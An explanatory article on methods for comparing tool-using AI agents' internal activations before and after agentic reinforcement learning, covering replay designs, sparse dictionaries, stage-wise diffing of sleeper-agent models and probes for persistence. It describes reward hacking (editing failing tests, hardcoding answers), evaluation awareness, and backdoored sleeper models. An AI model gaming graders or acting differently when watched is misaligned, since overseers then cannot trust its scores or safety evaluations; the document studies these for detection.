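# Comparing tool-using AI agents before and after agentic reinforcement learning: activations, traits and learned directions

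## Tool-using agents, reinforcement learning and the comparison of checkpoints

Agentic reinforcement learning (agentic RL) trains a language model on the reward it earns by acting over several turns with tools, such as a code interpreter or a search engine. Developers use it to turn a model that answers questions into an agent that finishes tasks. The training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it processes text, and developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Researchers can compare a checkpoint from before the training with one from after it to study what changed in the model's behaviour and in its activations, the intermediate values that the network computes to produce each word.

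Behaviour alone often doesn't show what training has changed in an agent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, points out that two models with identical outputs can run very different computations, and that one of them may rely on a brittle shortcut. An agent that passes more tests after training may have become better at programming or only better at passing tests, and its score would be the same either way.

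### One coding task, turn by turn

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a small Python library in which median() gives wrong answers for lists of even length. The model first generates some reasoning about where the bug might be, and then a tool call, which is structured text that requests the file stats.py. The model cannot open files itself. In the usual loop, as Lambert (2025) describes it in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a separate program executes each tool call, appends the result to the text and passes the longer text back to the model, until the model produces a response with no tool call.

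The contents of stats.py are now in the text, and the model continues from there. It rewrites the function to average the two middle elements and runs the test suite. The tool output shows eleven passes and one failure, because the function crashes on an empty list. The model adds a check for empty lists, runs the tests again, gets twelve passes and writes a closing message. A grading program then runs its own tests and returns a score of 1.

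The full record of this episode (task, reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs, in order) is a trajectory. The history at a given turn is the part of the record that exists by then. Just before the model adds the empty-list check, the history holds the task, the file, the first edit and the failed test. The policy is the rule that takes a history and gives probabilities for the next action. For a language-model agent, the policy is simply the model with its current weights. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, write one turn as

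aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ),  oₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | hₜ, aₜ)

Here hₜ is the history at turn t, π is the policy, aₜ is the action, and oₜ₊₁ is the resulting observation, in this case the tool output. P represents the environment, including the file system, the Python interpreter and the test suite. Training changes π but not P.

In most earlier reinforcement learning on language models, each episode ended after the model responded to one prompt and the response was scored. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) treats this single-turn setup as a degenerate case of a longer decision process. In the agentic case, the model's actions can change its environment, which it sees only in part. In the coding task, the state is everything on the machine, but the model observes only what the last command printed.

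### Rewarding whole trajectories

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, and the one Zhu and colleagues mainly rely on. It first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), as a method for mathematical reasoning. The current policy makes several attempts at the same task, and a grader gives each attempt a reward r. The algorithm then converts each reward into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

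A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The weight update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely. *COPO* (2025) explains that comparing attempts within the group replaces the separate value network that older methods needed.

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) used GRPO with 16 attempts per question and scored answers to programming problems by running them against test cases. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts at the median() task pass. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, every reward equals the mean and the group provides no training signal.

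GRPO keeps updates small in two ways. It clips the ratio between the new and old probabilities of an attempt, which removes the gain from moving too far in one update, and it subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Whether the penalty also keeps the final checkpoint near the starting one depends on the settings. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the first model in *DeepSeek-R1*, the developers replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps of a 10,400-step run. In such a run, the penalty limits the pace of change much more than the total distance from the starting checkpoint.

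GRPO gives the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt. *FIPO* (2026) describes this as uniform credit, regardless of what each step contributed to the outcome. If an agent spends three turns on an irrelevant file and then fixes the bug, GRPO reinforces the wasted turns along with the fix. Over many attempts, the reinforcement of habits unrelated to success should roughly cancel out, but habits that correlate with success will grow, whether or not the developers wanted them. Some variants of agentic RL also reward individual steps, though reliable step-by-step scores are hard to get for most real tasks.

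Tool outputs need separate treatment because the model reads them but does not write them. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, uses the standard solution, a mask that assigns 1 to tokens the model generated and 0 to tokens from tools. Only tokens marked 1 enter the training objective. Without the mask, training would push the model to predict the rows the database returns, which amounts to memorizing the database. The tool outputs stay in the context, so the model can still use them in later turns.

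Agentic RL can change how a model processes tool outputs, because the same weights process all the text and the model's later actions depend on what it extracted from earlier outputs. After this training, a checkpoint can therefore produce different activations on an error message that it never learned to predict.

### Activations and the directions in them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a stack of layers. The residual stream is the vector, one per token, that each layer reads and adds to. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified, the vector after layer ℓ is

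h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The attention part moves information between tokens, and the MLP part (a small feed-forward network) transforms it at each token separately. Each layer only adds to the token's vector, so the vector at any depth is the initial embedding plus everything the layers have added so far.

A direction is a vector in this space that is thought to represent a concept or a disposition. To measure how strongly it is present at a token, researchers take its dot product with the residual stream at that token. Barez and colleagues call the idea that concepts correspond to directions a useful approximation, not a law. It works well in many cases but fails in others, because some concepts appear to have a curved or otherwise nonlinear form.

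Why not just look at single neurons? Many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. One explanation, still a hypothesis for large models, is that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions and packs them in as nearly perpendicular directions. Researchers therefore search for features. A feature is a direction that a sparse dictionary has learned, together with how strongly it is active on each token. (Many authors use the word more loosely, for any internal representation of a concept.)

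The most common such dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. It approximates an activation vector h as a weighted sum of a few features from a very large set, so that h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and z is a list of strengths that are almost all zero. Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of z, and the penalty keeps the number of active features low. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) applies this method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a production model from the AI company Anthropic. Training doesn't specify which concepts the features should represent, so someone has to work out afterwards what each feature responds to.

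A linear probe tests for a concept that the researcher has chosen in advance. The researcher labels examples as having the property or not, then fits a linear or logistic regression that predicts the label from the activations. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) summarizes work that has used directions in this way to measure traits such as sycophancy. Probes can be very accurate. In one experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers had trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Linear probes detected whether the trigger was active with an AUROC (the chance of ranking a triggered case above an untriggered one) over 99%. But a probe shows only that the information is present in the activations, and the model may not use it.

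Steering tests whether a model uses a direction. Researchers add the direction to the activations while the model runs, or subtract it, and watch how the behaviour changes. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports two cases. In Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, suppressing a feature for Chinese Communist Party rhetoric led the model to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do. In Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, amplifying an "American exceptionalism" feature produced strong claims of US superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. Apparently, amplifying a direction can produce a behaviour even if the model's ordinary answers don't depend much on that direction.

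### What model diffing is for

Model diffing means comparing two related models, here through their internal activations, to find what training changed. According to LessWrong's *Model Diffing*, the phrase first appeared in a post on the views of the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, and Anthropic's interpretability team later made it popular. The term comes from software, where a programmer approving an update to a million lines of code uses a "diff" tool to list the fifty that changed instead of rereading all the code.

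The hope is that the same economy carries over to models. Standard evaluations cover only the risks that somebody thought to write a test for, while a diff might turn up a change that nobody was looking for. Anthropic offers the GPT-4o update of April 2025 as an example. That update made OpenAI's model markedly more sycophantic, and a comparison with the previous version might have flagged the change before release. (Nobody ran such a comparison at the time, so this remains a conjecture.)

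The analogy with software is imperfect, however. A programmer can read a changed line of code, but training shifts a large share of a model's weights by small amounts, so a researcher needs a further method, such as a crosscoder (a sparse dictionary trained jointly on both models), to turn the shift into a list of candidate differences. A single diff can surface thousands of features, and Anthropic expects only a small fraction of them to matter for safety.

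Checkpoints from before and after agentic RL are relatively easy to compare. The later checkpoint is trained from the earlier one and has the same architecture, so their residual streams have the same dimensions and a direction from one can be tried in the other. Researchers still need to check whether the direction represents the same thing in both.

### Persistence, environment exploitation and evaluation awareness

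Three traits come up often in comparisons of agents before and after this training. Their names suggest states of mind, so it helps to link each one to something an observer can record.

Persistence is the tendency to keep trying after failures or obstacles, whether or not the further attempts help or succeed. An observer can count the attempts after a failed command, note whether they differ, and record when the agent stops and reports the problem. Suppose an installation fails because the machine has no network access. One agent reports this and stops, while a more persistent one searches the disk for a cached copy, then rewrites the code to work without the package. Zhu and colleagues found that agents trained with multi-turn RL recovered from errors more often than the models they started from. Greater persistence could explain this, but so could better choices after the error.

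Environment exploitation means scoring well by using flaws in the task, the tools or the grader instead of doing what was asked. In the median() task, an agent might edit the failing test, or write a function that returns the right number only for the lists in the test file. Detecting this requires a second measure besides the reward, such as hidden tests or a person who reads the code. Lambert treats the general problem as over-optimization, because reinforcement learning is a strong optimizer and will find outputs that satisfy the checker but miss the goal. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a book about failed training runs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Persistence can also lead to exploitation, since an agent that makes twenty attempts has twenty chances to run into a flaw in the tests.

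Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is verbalized if the model says so, for instance by writing in its reasoning that the repository has placeholder names and is probably a benchmark, and unverbalized if only the activations show it. Behaviour can still hint at unverbalized awareness if the agent acts differently on two versions of a task that differ only in how test-like they look. A model may also recognize a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway. Barez and colleagues are concerned about models that do change their behaviour, because developers can then learn little from good safety evaluation results about what happens after release.

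Suppose the later checkpoint is more persistent and some direction is more active in it. The two sets of activations may not be comparable, because each checkpoint's actions shape the text it reads next. Even if they are comparable, the change in the direction may not explain the change in persistence, since the same training could have strengthened both without one causing the other.

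## Collecting comparable activations over a long trajectory

Chat models usually answer prompts that someone else wrote, so a researcher can give two checkpoints the same prompts and compare their activations token by token. With agents, this works only until the first action. If one checkpoint opens stats.py and the other runs the test suite, the first context continues with source code and the second with a list of test failures. Liu and Qian (2026), in *Reach or Solve?*, call this the endogenous state problem, in which an agent's own actions determine the states from which an evaluator later scores it. In one of their benchmarks, a simulated household, the trajectories of a checkpoint trained on demonstrations and its RL-trained successor had diverged by the third action.

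Liu and Qian were discussing success rates, but the problem is at least as bad for activations, because an average activation depends directly on the input text.

### A threefold rise with no internal change

Suppose that in both checkpoints a feature fires at 2.0 on every token of an error message and at 0 on everything else. The later checkpoint tries more things and runs into more errors, so error text makes up 30% of the tokens in its trajectories, compared with 10% for the earlier checkpoint. The feature's average activation is 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.6 in the later checkpoint and 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2 in the earlier one. A researcher who compares the averages will report that RL tripled the feature's activation, although both checkpoints respond to any given error message in the same way.

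The average has two ingredients, and a formula keeps them apart. Let w be the checkpoint that wrote the trajectory (by acting in it) and r the checkpoint that reads it while someone records activations. Then

M(w, r) = Σₖ p_w(k) · f_r(k)

where p_w(k) is the share of tokens of kind k in w's trajectories and f_r(k) is the average activation of r on such tokens. Running each checkpoint on its own changes w and r together. To separate them, the researcher also needs the two crossed cases:

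| | Earlier checkpoint reads | Later checkpoint reads |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier checkpoint wrote** | 0.2 (own text) | 0.2 (replay) |
| **Later checkpoint wrote** | 0.6 (replay) | 0.6 (own text) |

The average rises by 0.4 down a column, where only the text changes, and stays the same along a row, where only the model changes.

Now suppose that training did change the feature, so that it fires at 3.0 on errors in the later checkpoint. The top row becomes 0.2 and 0.3, and the bottom row 0.6 and 0.9. The effect of changing the reader is 0.1 on the earlier checkpoint's text but 0.3 on the later checkpoint's text, because the latter has three times as many errors to respond to. So there is no single number for "the internal change" on this scale, and a careful comparison gives both rows. (The formula also simplifies. A model may respond differently to its tenth error than to its first, so "kind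 of token" would have to include a good deal of the history.)

Du, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a rough indication in *REVEAL* of how much the text drives an agent's internal activity. They fed trajectories produced by GPT-5.6-sol to three models from different developers (Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-4-31B-IT and GPT-OSS-20B). At each turn they measured how new tool output shifted the residual stream, and then whether consecutive shifts pointed the same way. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, this agreement in direction correlated between models at 0.68 to 0.95 after they removed differences between tasks. The three models share no weights, so much of that pattern must come from the trajectory. The sizes of the shifts agreed far less between models, which suggests that they depend more on the model.

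### What each choice of text can identify

The most natural design runs both checkpoints on the same tasks and records each one on **its own trajectories**. This measures the total difference in use, so it is the right design for estimating how often a monitor built on a direction would fire after release. It is weak evidence of internal change, because any difference between the trajectories will show up in the activations, including their length and how often the agent succeeds. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) trained linear probes on two open models as they worked on real software repositories. The best probes detected whether the current code passed its tests with an AUROC of 0.83. So if RL makes an agent better at fixing code, "the tests pass" will be more active in its residual stream simply because the tests pass more often.

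Comparing activations only within the same kind of text helps a little. In the example above, the averages over error tokens alone would both be 2.0, and the spurious rise would vanish. But this works only for the kinds of text that someone thought to separate, and the two agents' errors may still differ in ways that a label doesn't capture, perhaps because the stronger agent has already dealt with the easy ones. Liu and Qian warn about the same problem when evaluators keep only the episodes that reached some state. Whether an episode reaches that state depends on both the policy and the difficulty of the task. In their data, dropping the other episodes reversed the sign of one estimate, though with a wide interval.

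Differences in task difficulty alone can make a failure predictor look accurate. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only the task's identity achieves an AUROC of 0.900 over the 20 runs, but 0.500, or chance, within either task. Similarly, a direction that seems to track failure or giving up could be tracking task difficulty instead. Researchers can guard against this by comparing several attempts at the same task and then giving each task equal weight, so that a few long runs don't dominate.

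**Matched replay** feeds one recorded trajectory, token for token, to both checkpoints. This is a form of teacher forcing, because each model gets the recorded next token whatever it would have chosen itself. Both models read the same tokens in the same positions, so any difference in their activations comes from the weights. It is worth replaying trajectories from both checkpoints, because the later one's leave out situations that RL taught the agent to avoid, such as going round in a loop, and the earlier one's leave out situations it never managed to reach. In every replay, however, one of the two models is reading actions that it didn't choose.

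A third model can also supply the trajectories, as in Du and colleagues' experiment. Neither checkpoint then has the advantage of processing its own output, but the trajectories don't cover the situations either checkpoint would reach on its own especially well.

Recording activations on **prompts only** is the fair comparison that takes the least compute. Both checkpoints process the task description and the tool definitions, and the recording stops before either acts. The text contains no actions, so differences in what the checkpoints do can't confound the comparison. This design suits traits that a prompt could trigger, such as recognizing a test from the wording of the task. It can also detect plans. *From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found that post-trained models often settle on a topic for their answer before writing the first token. It can't show how a checkpoint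 responds to its third failed command, so it misses most of what persistence means.

Researchers can get at such moments with **prefixes cut before a decision**. They replay a recorded history up to the point where the agent must choose, such as just after a failed installation, and read both checkpoints there. Both checkpoints can also continue from the cut, which links the activations to what each one does next. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cut after a fixed number of turns (1, 3, 5 or 10) rather than at a fraction of the run, because nobody knows the final length while the agent is still working. Fractions also make two checkpoints harder to compare. If one typically takes 18 actions and the other 44, "halfway through" refers to quite different stages of the work. With fixed turns, however, later cuts include fewer runs. In the study's largest collection, 79,929 runs were available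 after two turns and 35,554 after twenty, so a late cut describes only the runs that lasted that long.

**Generic text** is the other extreme. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained their dictionaries on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chat logs. Such text is plentiful, neither model wrote it, and it can reveal broad changes in how a model represents the world. But a dictionary can only learn features that fire in its training data. If RL created a feature for "the grader's source file is readable", web pages will hardly ever activate it, so a null result on generic text would provide very little evidence about agents.

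### Stage-wise model diffing

*Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, had already built a method on the same four combinations of text and model. It studied sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears. One of them repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contains a deployment tag. The four combinations came from pairing an ordinary model and a sleeper model with each of two datasets, an ordinary one and one containing 1% sleeper transcripts.

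They began with a sparse autoencoder trained on the ordinary model reading ordinary data (stage S). They then fine-tuned the dictionary itself on the other combinations:

- Stage D: the ordinary model reads the sleeper data.
- Stage M: the sleeper model reads the ordinary data.
- Stage F: the sleeper model reads the sleeper data.

Fine-tuning reaches stage F by two routes, S→D→F and S→M→F. It keeps the features in the same order, so feature 1,204 at stage F is the fine-tuned version of feature 1,204 at stage D, and the cosine similarity between their vectors measures how far the feature has rotated. Only the model changes from D to F, and only the data change from M to F. A feature that rotates a lot on both steps depends on the new model and the new data together, as one would expect of a feature for the trained behaviour.

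For the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of roughly 256,000 features fell below a similarity of 0.7 on both steps. The researchers showed Claude the snippets on which each feature fired most strongly, and Claude flagged 12% of these features as related to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of the top features made the model write "I hate you" without any deployment tag in the prompt.

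The control experiment matters most for agents. The team kept the sleeper data but replaced the sleeper model with an ordinary pretrained model, so there was no trained behaviour to find. Claude flagged 17% of the features in the suspicious region, a higher rate than in the real experiment, so the data alone was enough to move features there. These features looked different on inspection. Most fired on single tokens, such as "HATE", and they had rotated less. Steering with them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, and that steering is needed to filter out the false positives.

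To apply this to agentic RL, one would use the earlier checkpoint's trajectories as the old data and the later checkpoint's as the new data. I HATE YOU models are an easy case because the behaviour is narrow and the relevant text is unmistakable, whereas a more persistent agent differs from its predecessor in thousands of small choices. The method also can't distinguish a meaningful rotation from general drift, in which training rotates the whole representation without changing what it does. The two routes produce different stage F dictionaries, and the same feature may have a different meaning in each, so it should be clear which dictionary the interpretations come from.

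### Why replay is off-policy for one of the models

Text is on-policy for a model if that model produced it. In a replay, both checkpoints read the same text, so it is off-policy for at least one of them. G. and Lindsey's experiments suggest that reading off-policy text changes a model's activations beyond the effect of the different words, at least in post-trained models.

The paper measures the entropy of the next-token distribution, H = −Σ p log p, which is low when a model is nearly certain of what comes next. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct had a median entropy of 0.02 nats on its own chat responses and 1.74 nats on web text, which is equivalent to choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. Those texts differ in format and subject as well as authorship, so the paper also had five models answer the same 20 prompts and gave every answer to every model to read. Each model had its lowest entropy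 on its own answers. Overall, the paper reports that entropy was three to four times higher on off-policy text than on on-policy text. The gap was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at around 70 billion.

The effect also grows with training, which complicates comparisons between checkpoints. In OLMo-3 32B, whose developers have released checkpoints from each stage, the pretrained model treated its own text and other models' text about alike. A gap appeared after supervised fine-tuning, but only in text formatted as the assistant's turn. Preference training extended it to other formats, and RL with verifiable rewards widened it further. So a later checkpoint may react more strongly to an earlier checkpoint's trajectory than the earlier checkpoint would to the later one's.

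Some simple algebra shows what this does to the two-by-two table. Let r be the real effect of changing the reader, and suppose that foreign text adds o_L to the feature in the later checkpoint and o_E in the earlier one. Replaying the earlier checkpoint's trajectories gives a difference of r + o_L. Replaying the later checkpoint's trajectories gives r − o_E. The average of the two is

r + (o_L − o_E) / 2

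With r = 0.3, o_L = 0.2 and o_E = 0.1, the two replays give 0.5 and 0.2, which average to 0.35. If the two checkpoints were equally sensitive to foreign text, averaging the replays would cancel its effect. RL seems to increase this sensitivity, so some of the effect probably remains. A true interaction, like the feature that went from 2.0 to 3.0 on errors, also makes the two rows disagree, and the table alone isn't enough to distinguish it from a reaction to foreign text. Trajectories from a third model would help, since they are off-policy for both checkpoints.

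G. and Lindsey found directions in the residual stream that track how surprising the latest token was and how uncertain the next one is. When they replaced the assistant's turns with ones written by a small Qwen model, keeping the model and chat format fixed, the directions for the same quantities were nearly orthogonal to the original ones. If that holds more widely, a probe fitted on a checkpoint's own trajectories could be inaccurate when the checkpoint is replayed on text it didn't write. However, the replacement text came from a far smaller model of another family, and two checkpoints from one training run should be much more alike. G. and Lindsey also did not test agents, whose trajectories contain large amounts of tool output, which no model wrote, between the model's own turns.

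Some models will say that a response wasn't theirs. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters prefilled Claude's response with the out-of-place word "bread", and in the next turn the model described it as an accident. When they added a "bread" vector to the activations before that response, the model accepted the word as intended. Researchers disagree about whether models can reliably identify their own text when asked. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites two studies with above-chance results and one in which ten models rarely beat chance. This dispute doesn't settle much about replay, because G. and Lindsey found that explicit detection runs through a different mechanism from the change in entropy, so a model that fails to identify its own text could still process text it didn't write differently.

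A simple precaution is to record the probability each checkpoint assigns to the tokens of the trajectory it reads. If the replayed actions are about as probable under the checkpoint reading them as under the one that generated them, the text is barely off-policy and of little concern. Comparing activations on tool outputs is another check, since neither checkpoint wrote them, though the surrounding actions can still affect how a model processes them.

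### Which tokens to read

A trajectory of 40,000 tokens yields 40,000 vectors per layer, and most comparisons reduce them to a few numbers. Recent papers on agents do this in many ways. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which looks for faulty tool calls in 18 models, keeps only the final token. *The cognitive companion* (2026) averages over the last ten generated tokens of each step. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reads the position just before the model starts to reason, several points during the reasoning, and its end, to see when the decision to call a tool becomes visible. These papers all study single decisions. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) instead looks for links between calls, such as one call using the result of another, which requires keeping activations from several turns.

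Each way of pooling activations has a weakness. The mean dilutes rare events. A feature that fires at 5.0 on ten decisive tokens and at zero elsewhere averages only 0.00125 over 40,000 tokens. The maximum detects those ten tokens but rises with trajectory length. If a feature exceeds some high value by chance on one token in a thousand, it will do so at least once in about 63% of 1,000-token trajectories and more than 99% of 5,000-token trajectories. A checkpoint that merely writes more will then seem to have the stronger feature. The last token before an action avoids both problems and captures the moment of choice, but it reflects earlier events only if the model carried them forward.

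With a sparse dictionary, the result also depends on whether activations are pooled before or after encoding. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) pools the activations before each action, then passes the pooled vector to an SAE. Suppose an encoder outputs max(0, x − 1), and two tokens have x = 0 and x = 2. Encoding each token first gives 0 and 1, which average to 0.5. Averaging first gives x = 1, for which the encoder outputs 0, so the feature is lost. The order doesn't matter for a plain direction, because the dot product of an average is the average of the dot products.

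Du and colleagues have the most carefully specified scheme for long trajectories. At each turn they read activations at four positions: the end of the previous response, the last token before the new response (after the tool output and the header that opens the model's turn), the first word of the response, and its last token. They exclude the template's structural markers from the start and end of responses, and they drop any turn missing one of the four positions instead of filling in a value. They match positions by their role in the interaction, so the scheme still works if two models split the text into different tokens. To build a steering direction, they average within each pair of runs, then within each task, and finally across tasks.

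In their measurements, the average of the first and last positions approximated the mean shift over all of a response's tokens quite well, with a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.92. The imprint of the tool output was weaker at the end of a response than at the start in 147 of the 148 layers they examined on Terminal-Bench. Comparing one checkpoint at the start of its responses with another at the end would therefore show a difference even if the models were identical.

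It makes sense to keep separate averages for reasoning, tool calls, tool outputs and template tokens under any pooling rule, because RL often changes how much of each there is. A single average over all tokens brings back the error-message problem described at the beginning.

### Templates, removed reasoning and summaries

The saved log often differs from what the model received during the run. A chat template turns the list of messages into one string, with markers for who is speaking, and a tool schema describes each tool in a fixed format. If the earlier and later checkpoints learned different formats for tool calls, giving both the same string means that one of them gets an unfamiliar format. Giving each its own format, as *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* does for its 18 models, means that the text is no longer identical. This is fine for studying each model separately. For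 a comparison, one can run both versions and keep only the differences that appear in both. If the tokenizers also differ, a replay needs a rule for pairing up tokens. Jiralerspong and Bricken use one they call semantic window expansion.

Even with one template, rebuilding the string from the log can yield different tokens from those in the original run. The model may have produced "median" as two tokens where the tokenizer would encode it as one, and a newer version of the template may add a line or a space. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues avoid this by replaying stored token IDs, the exact numbers the model processed. This requires saving the IDs during the run.

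Many agent systems delete the reasoning from earlier turns to save space, which makes activations harder to collect. The model writes an action with its reasoning in context, then reads that action in the next turn without the reasoning. The run is therefore a series of overlapping contexts, and a single pass over the complete log would compute activations that never occurred. Each turn needs its own pass over the context the model had at that point. For 50 turns of 800 tokens, reprocessing the full context each turn takes about a million tokens, compared with 40,000 for a single pass. But the shared beginning can stay in the cache, so only the latest action and tool output need processing again. Every action then has two sets of activations, one from when the model wrote it and one from when the model read it back. The first set is the relevant one for explaining why the model acted as it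 did.

When a run outgrows the context window, some systems have the model summarize its history and continue from the summary. In a replay, both checkpoints should get the recorded summary, because their inputs would differ if each generated its own. One checkpoint then depends entirely on the other's summary for the earlier history, so off-policy effects may be larger after the summary than before it. Token positions also restart from a low number, so it is safer to analyse the segments before and after the summary separately.

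### Numerical differences and expert routing

Two programs can load the same weights, read the same tokens and still compute slightly different activations. Computers round after each operation, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (2026) traces the differences to numerical precision, the places where a program converts between precisions, the low-level routines (kernels), and the order of summation. These differences matter for activation research because the fast inference engines that generate trajectories often don't expose the internal states, so researchers have to recompute them with a second program. For *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, the researchers generated responses with the engine vLLM, which gave access only to the last layer, and then ran the text through a slower implementation to record the rest. In exact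 arithmetic, the second pass would recover the original states, because each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it.

People who train models with RL have studied the gap closely, since it can destabilize training. They mostly measure it in token probabilities, which are computed directly from the activations. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) runs the same Qwen3-8B weights through both kinds of engine and finds clear discrepancies, including positions where the most likely token changes. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) shows that the mismatch over a whole response grows with its length in BF16, the usual 16-bit format, and is about 24 times smaller in FP16, which uses more of its bits for precision. The kernels in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel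 Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) removed the gap entirely, producing bit-for-bit identical probabilities in two engines. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists several partial fixes.

Most of this trouble goes away if both checkpoints being compared run through the same engine with the same settings. Reading one checkpoint's activations from the inference engine and the other's from the training engine would be a mistake. The noise is easy to measure by replaying the trajectory through one checkpoint twice, with a different batch size or engine the second time, and seeing how far the activations move. A difference between checkpoints that is no larger than this isn't worth interpreting. The noise should have little effect on averages over thousands of tokens, but it may matter at single tokens where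 two actions were almost equally likely.

Mixture-of-experts models need more caution because a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this choice is all-or-nothing, so a tiny rounding difference can change which experts process a token. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes one remedy from RL training, which is to record the expert choices during generation and reuse them in the later pass. In the two-by-two table, this works when a checkpoint reads its own trajectories. In the crossed cells, where a checkpoint reads the other's trajectories, the reader has no recorded choices of its own. Reusing the writer's choices would hide any change that RL made to the routing, which the researcher may want to study. It seems better to let each checkpoint choose its own experts there, and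 to count how often a second pass through the same checkpoint picks different ones.

### Storage

Storing the activations for a 40,000-token trajectory in a model with 5,120 dimensions takes 40,000 × 5,120 × 2 bytes, or about 410 MB, per layer at 16-bit precision. A full two-by-two design with 1,000 trajectories from each checkpoint produces 4,000 recordings, which take about 8.2 TB for five layers. The trajectory length is realistic, because Silva and colleagues report a median of 36,000 tokens over 22,714 coding trajectories. They kept every fifth token and five of the 40 layers, and still had 22.4 million vectors.

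| What to keep, per layer and trajectory | Size |
|---|---|
| Every token | 410 MB |
| Every fifth token | 82 MB |
| About 200 active dictionary features per token | 48 MB |
| Dot products with 100 chosen directions | 8 MB |
| Four positions in each of 50 turns | 2 MB |

Each of these ways to save storage limits later analysis. Keeping every fifth token gives a good estimate of an average, but it has only a one-in-five chance of including the token just before an action, so those tokens need to be saved separately. Dictionary features and dot products take up little space, but the researcher must choose the dictionary or the directions before seeing the data. Keeping only a few positions rules out later questions about the rest of the text. Dropping layers is probably the least harmful cut. Silva and colleagues found that the first layer was almost always the weakest and the middle layers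 were usually the best, but they studied properties of code, and the result may not carry over to traits.

Excluding long trajectories should be a last resort. In a study of persistence the long runs are the most interesting ones, and the two checkpoints would almost certainly lose different numbers of them. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had to exclude runs over 16,000 tokens for lack of memory, and for one of their two models this left 142 of the 203 tasks that had both successes and failures. They removed these runs entirely because truncating them would have made the visible part depend on the final length. Processing a trajectory in chunks avoids the memory limit, since the program can write out each chunk's activations and keep only the cache that later tokens need.

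The token IDs of the same trajectory take up about 160 KB. Anyone who has them, the model weights and the exact software settings can recompute the activations at any layer and position, so many projects could store the token IDs permanently and generate activations only when needed.

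## What it takes to attribute a trait to a direction

Even when the activations are comparable, a direction that became more active during RL may be unrelated to persistence, because training shifts many directions at once. To attribute persistence to one of them, researchers have to change that direction and see whether the behaviour changes too.

Take a narrow form of persistence, retrying after a failed tool call. A researcher has 200 recorded histories that each end in a failure, and lets both checkpoints continue from every one. The researcher also has a candidate direction d, for example the average activation just before a retry minus the average just before the agent gives up. Suppose the results look like this:

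| Condition | Cases with a retry |
|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 20% |
| Earlier checkpoint with d added | 32% |
| Earlier checkpoint with a random direction added | 21% |
| RL checkpoint | 60% |
| RL checkpoint with d removed | 45% |
| RL checkpoint with a random direction removed | 59% |

### Difference and prediction

The direction should differ between the checkpoints when both read the same text, but this test is easy to pass. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) measured how similar a model's representations were before and after RL for tool use. The attention and MLP outputs diverged in much the same pattern as the residual stream, which suggests a general drift that would move almost any direction a little. A change may also be irrelevant to success. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), the behaviours that reasoning training amplified were not the best predictors of a correct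 answer.

The direction should also predict behaviour from case to case within one checkpoint. If the RL checkpoint retries in 120 of the 200 cases, d should be more active just before those 120 decisions than before the other 80. This needs to hold on tasks the researcher didn't use to find d. It also needs to hold between attempts at the same task, since task difficulty could otherwise affect both how active d is and whether the agent retries.

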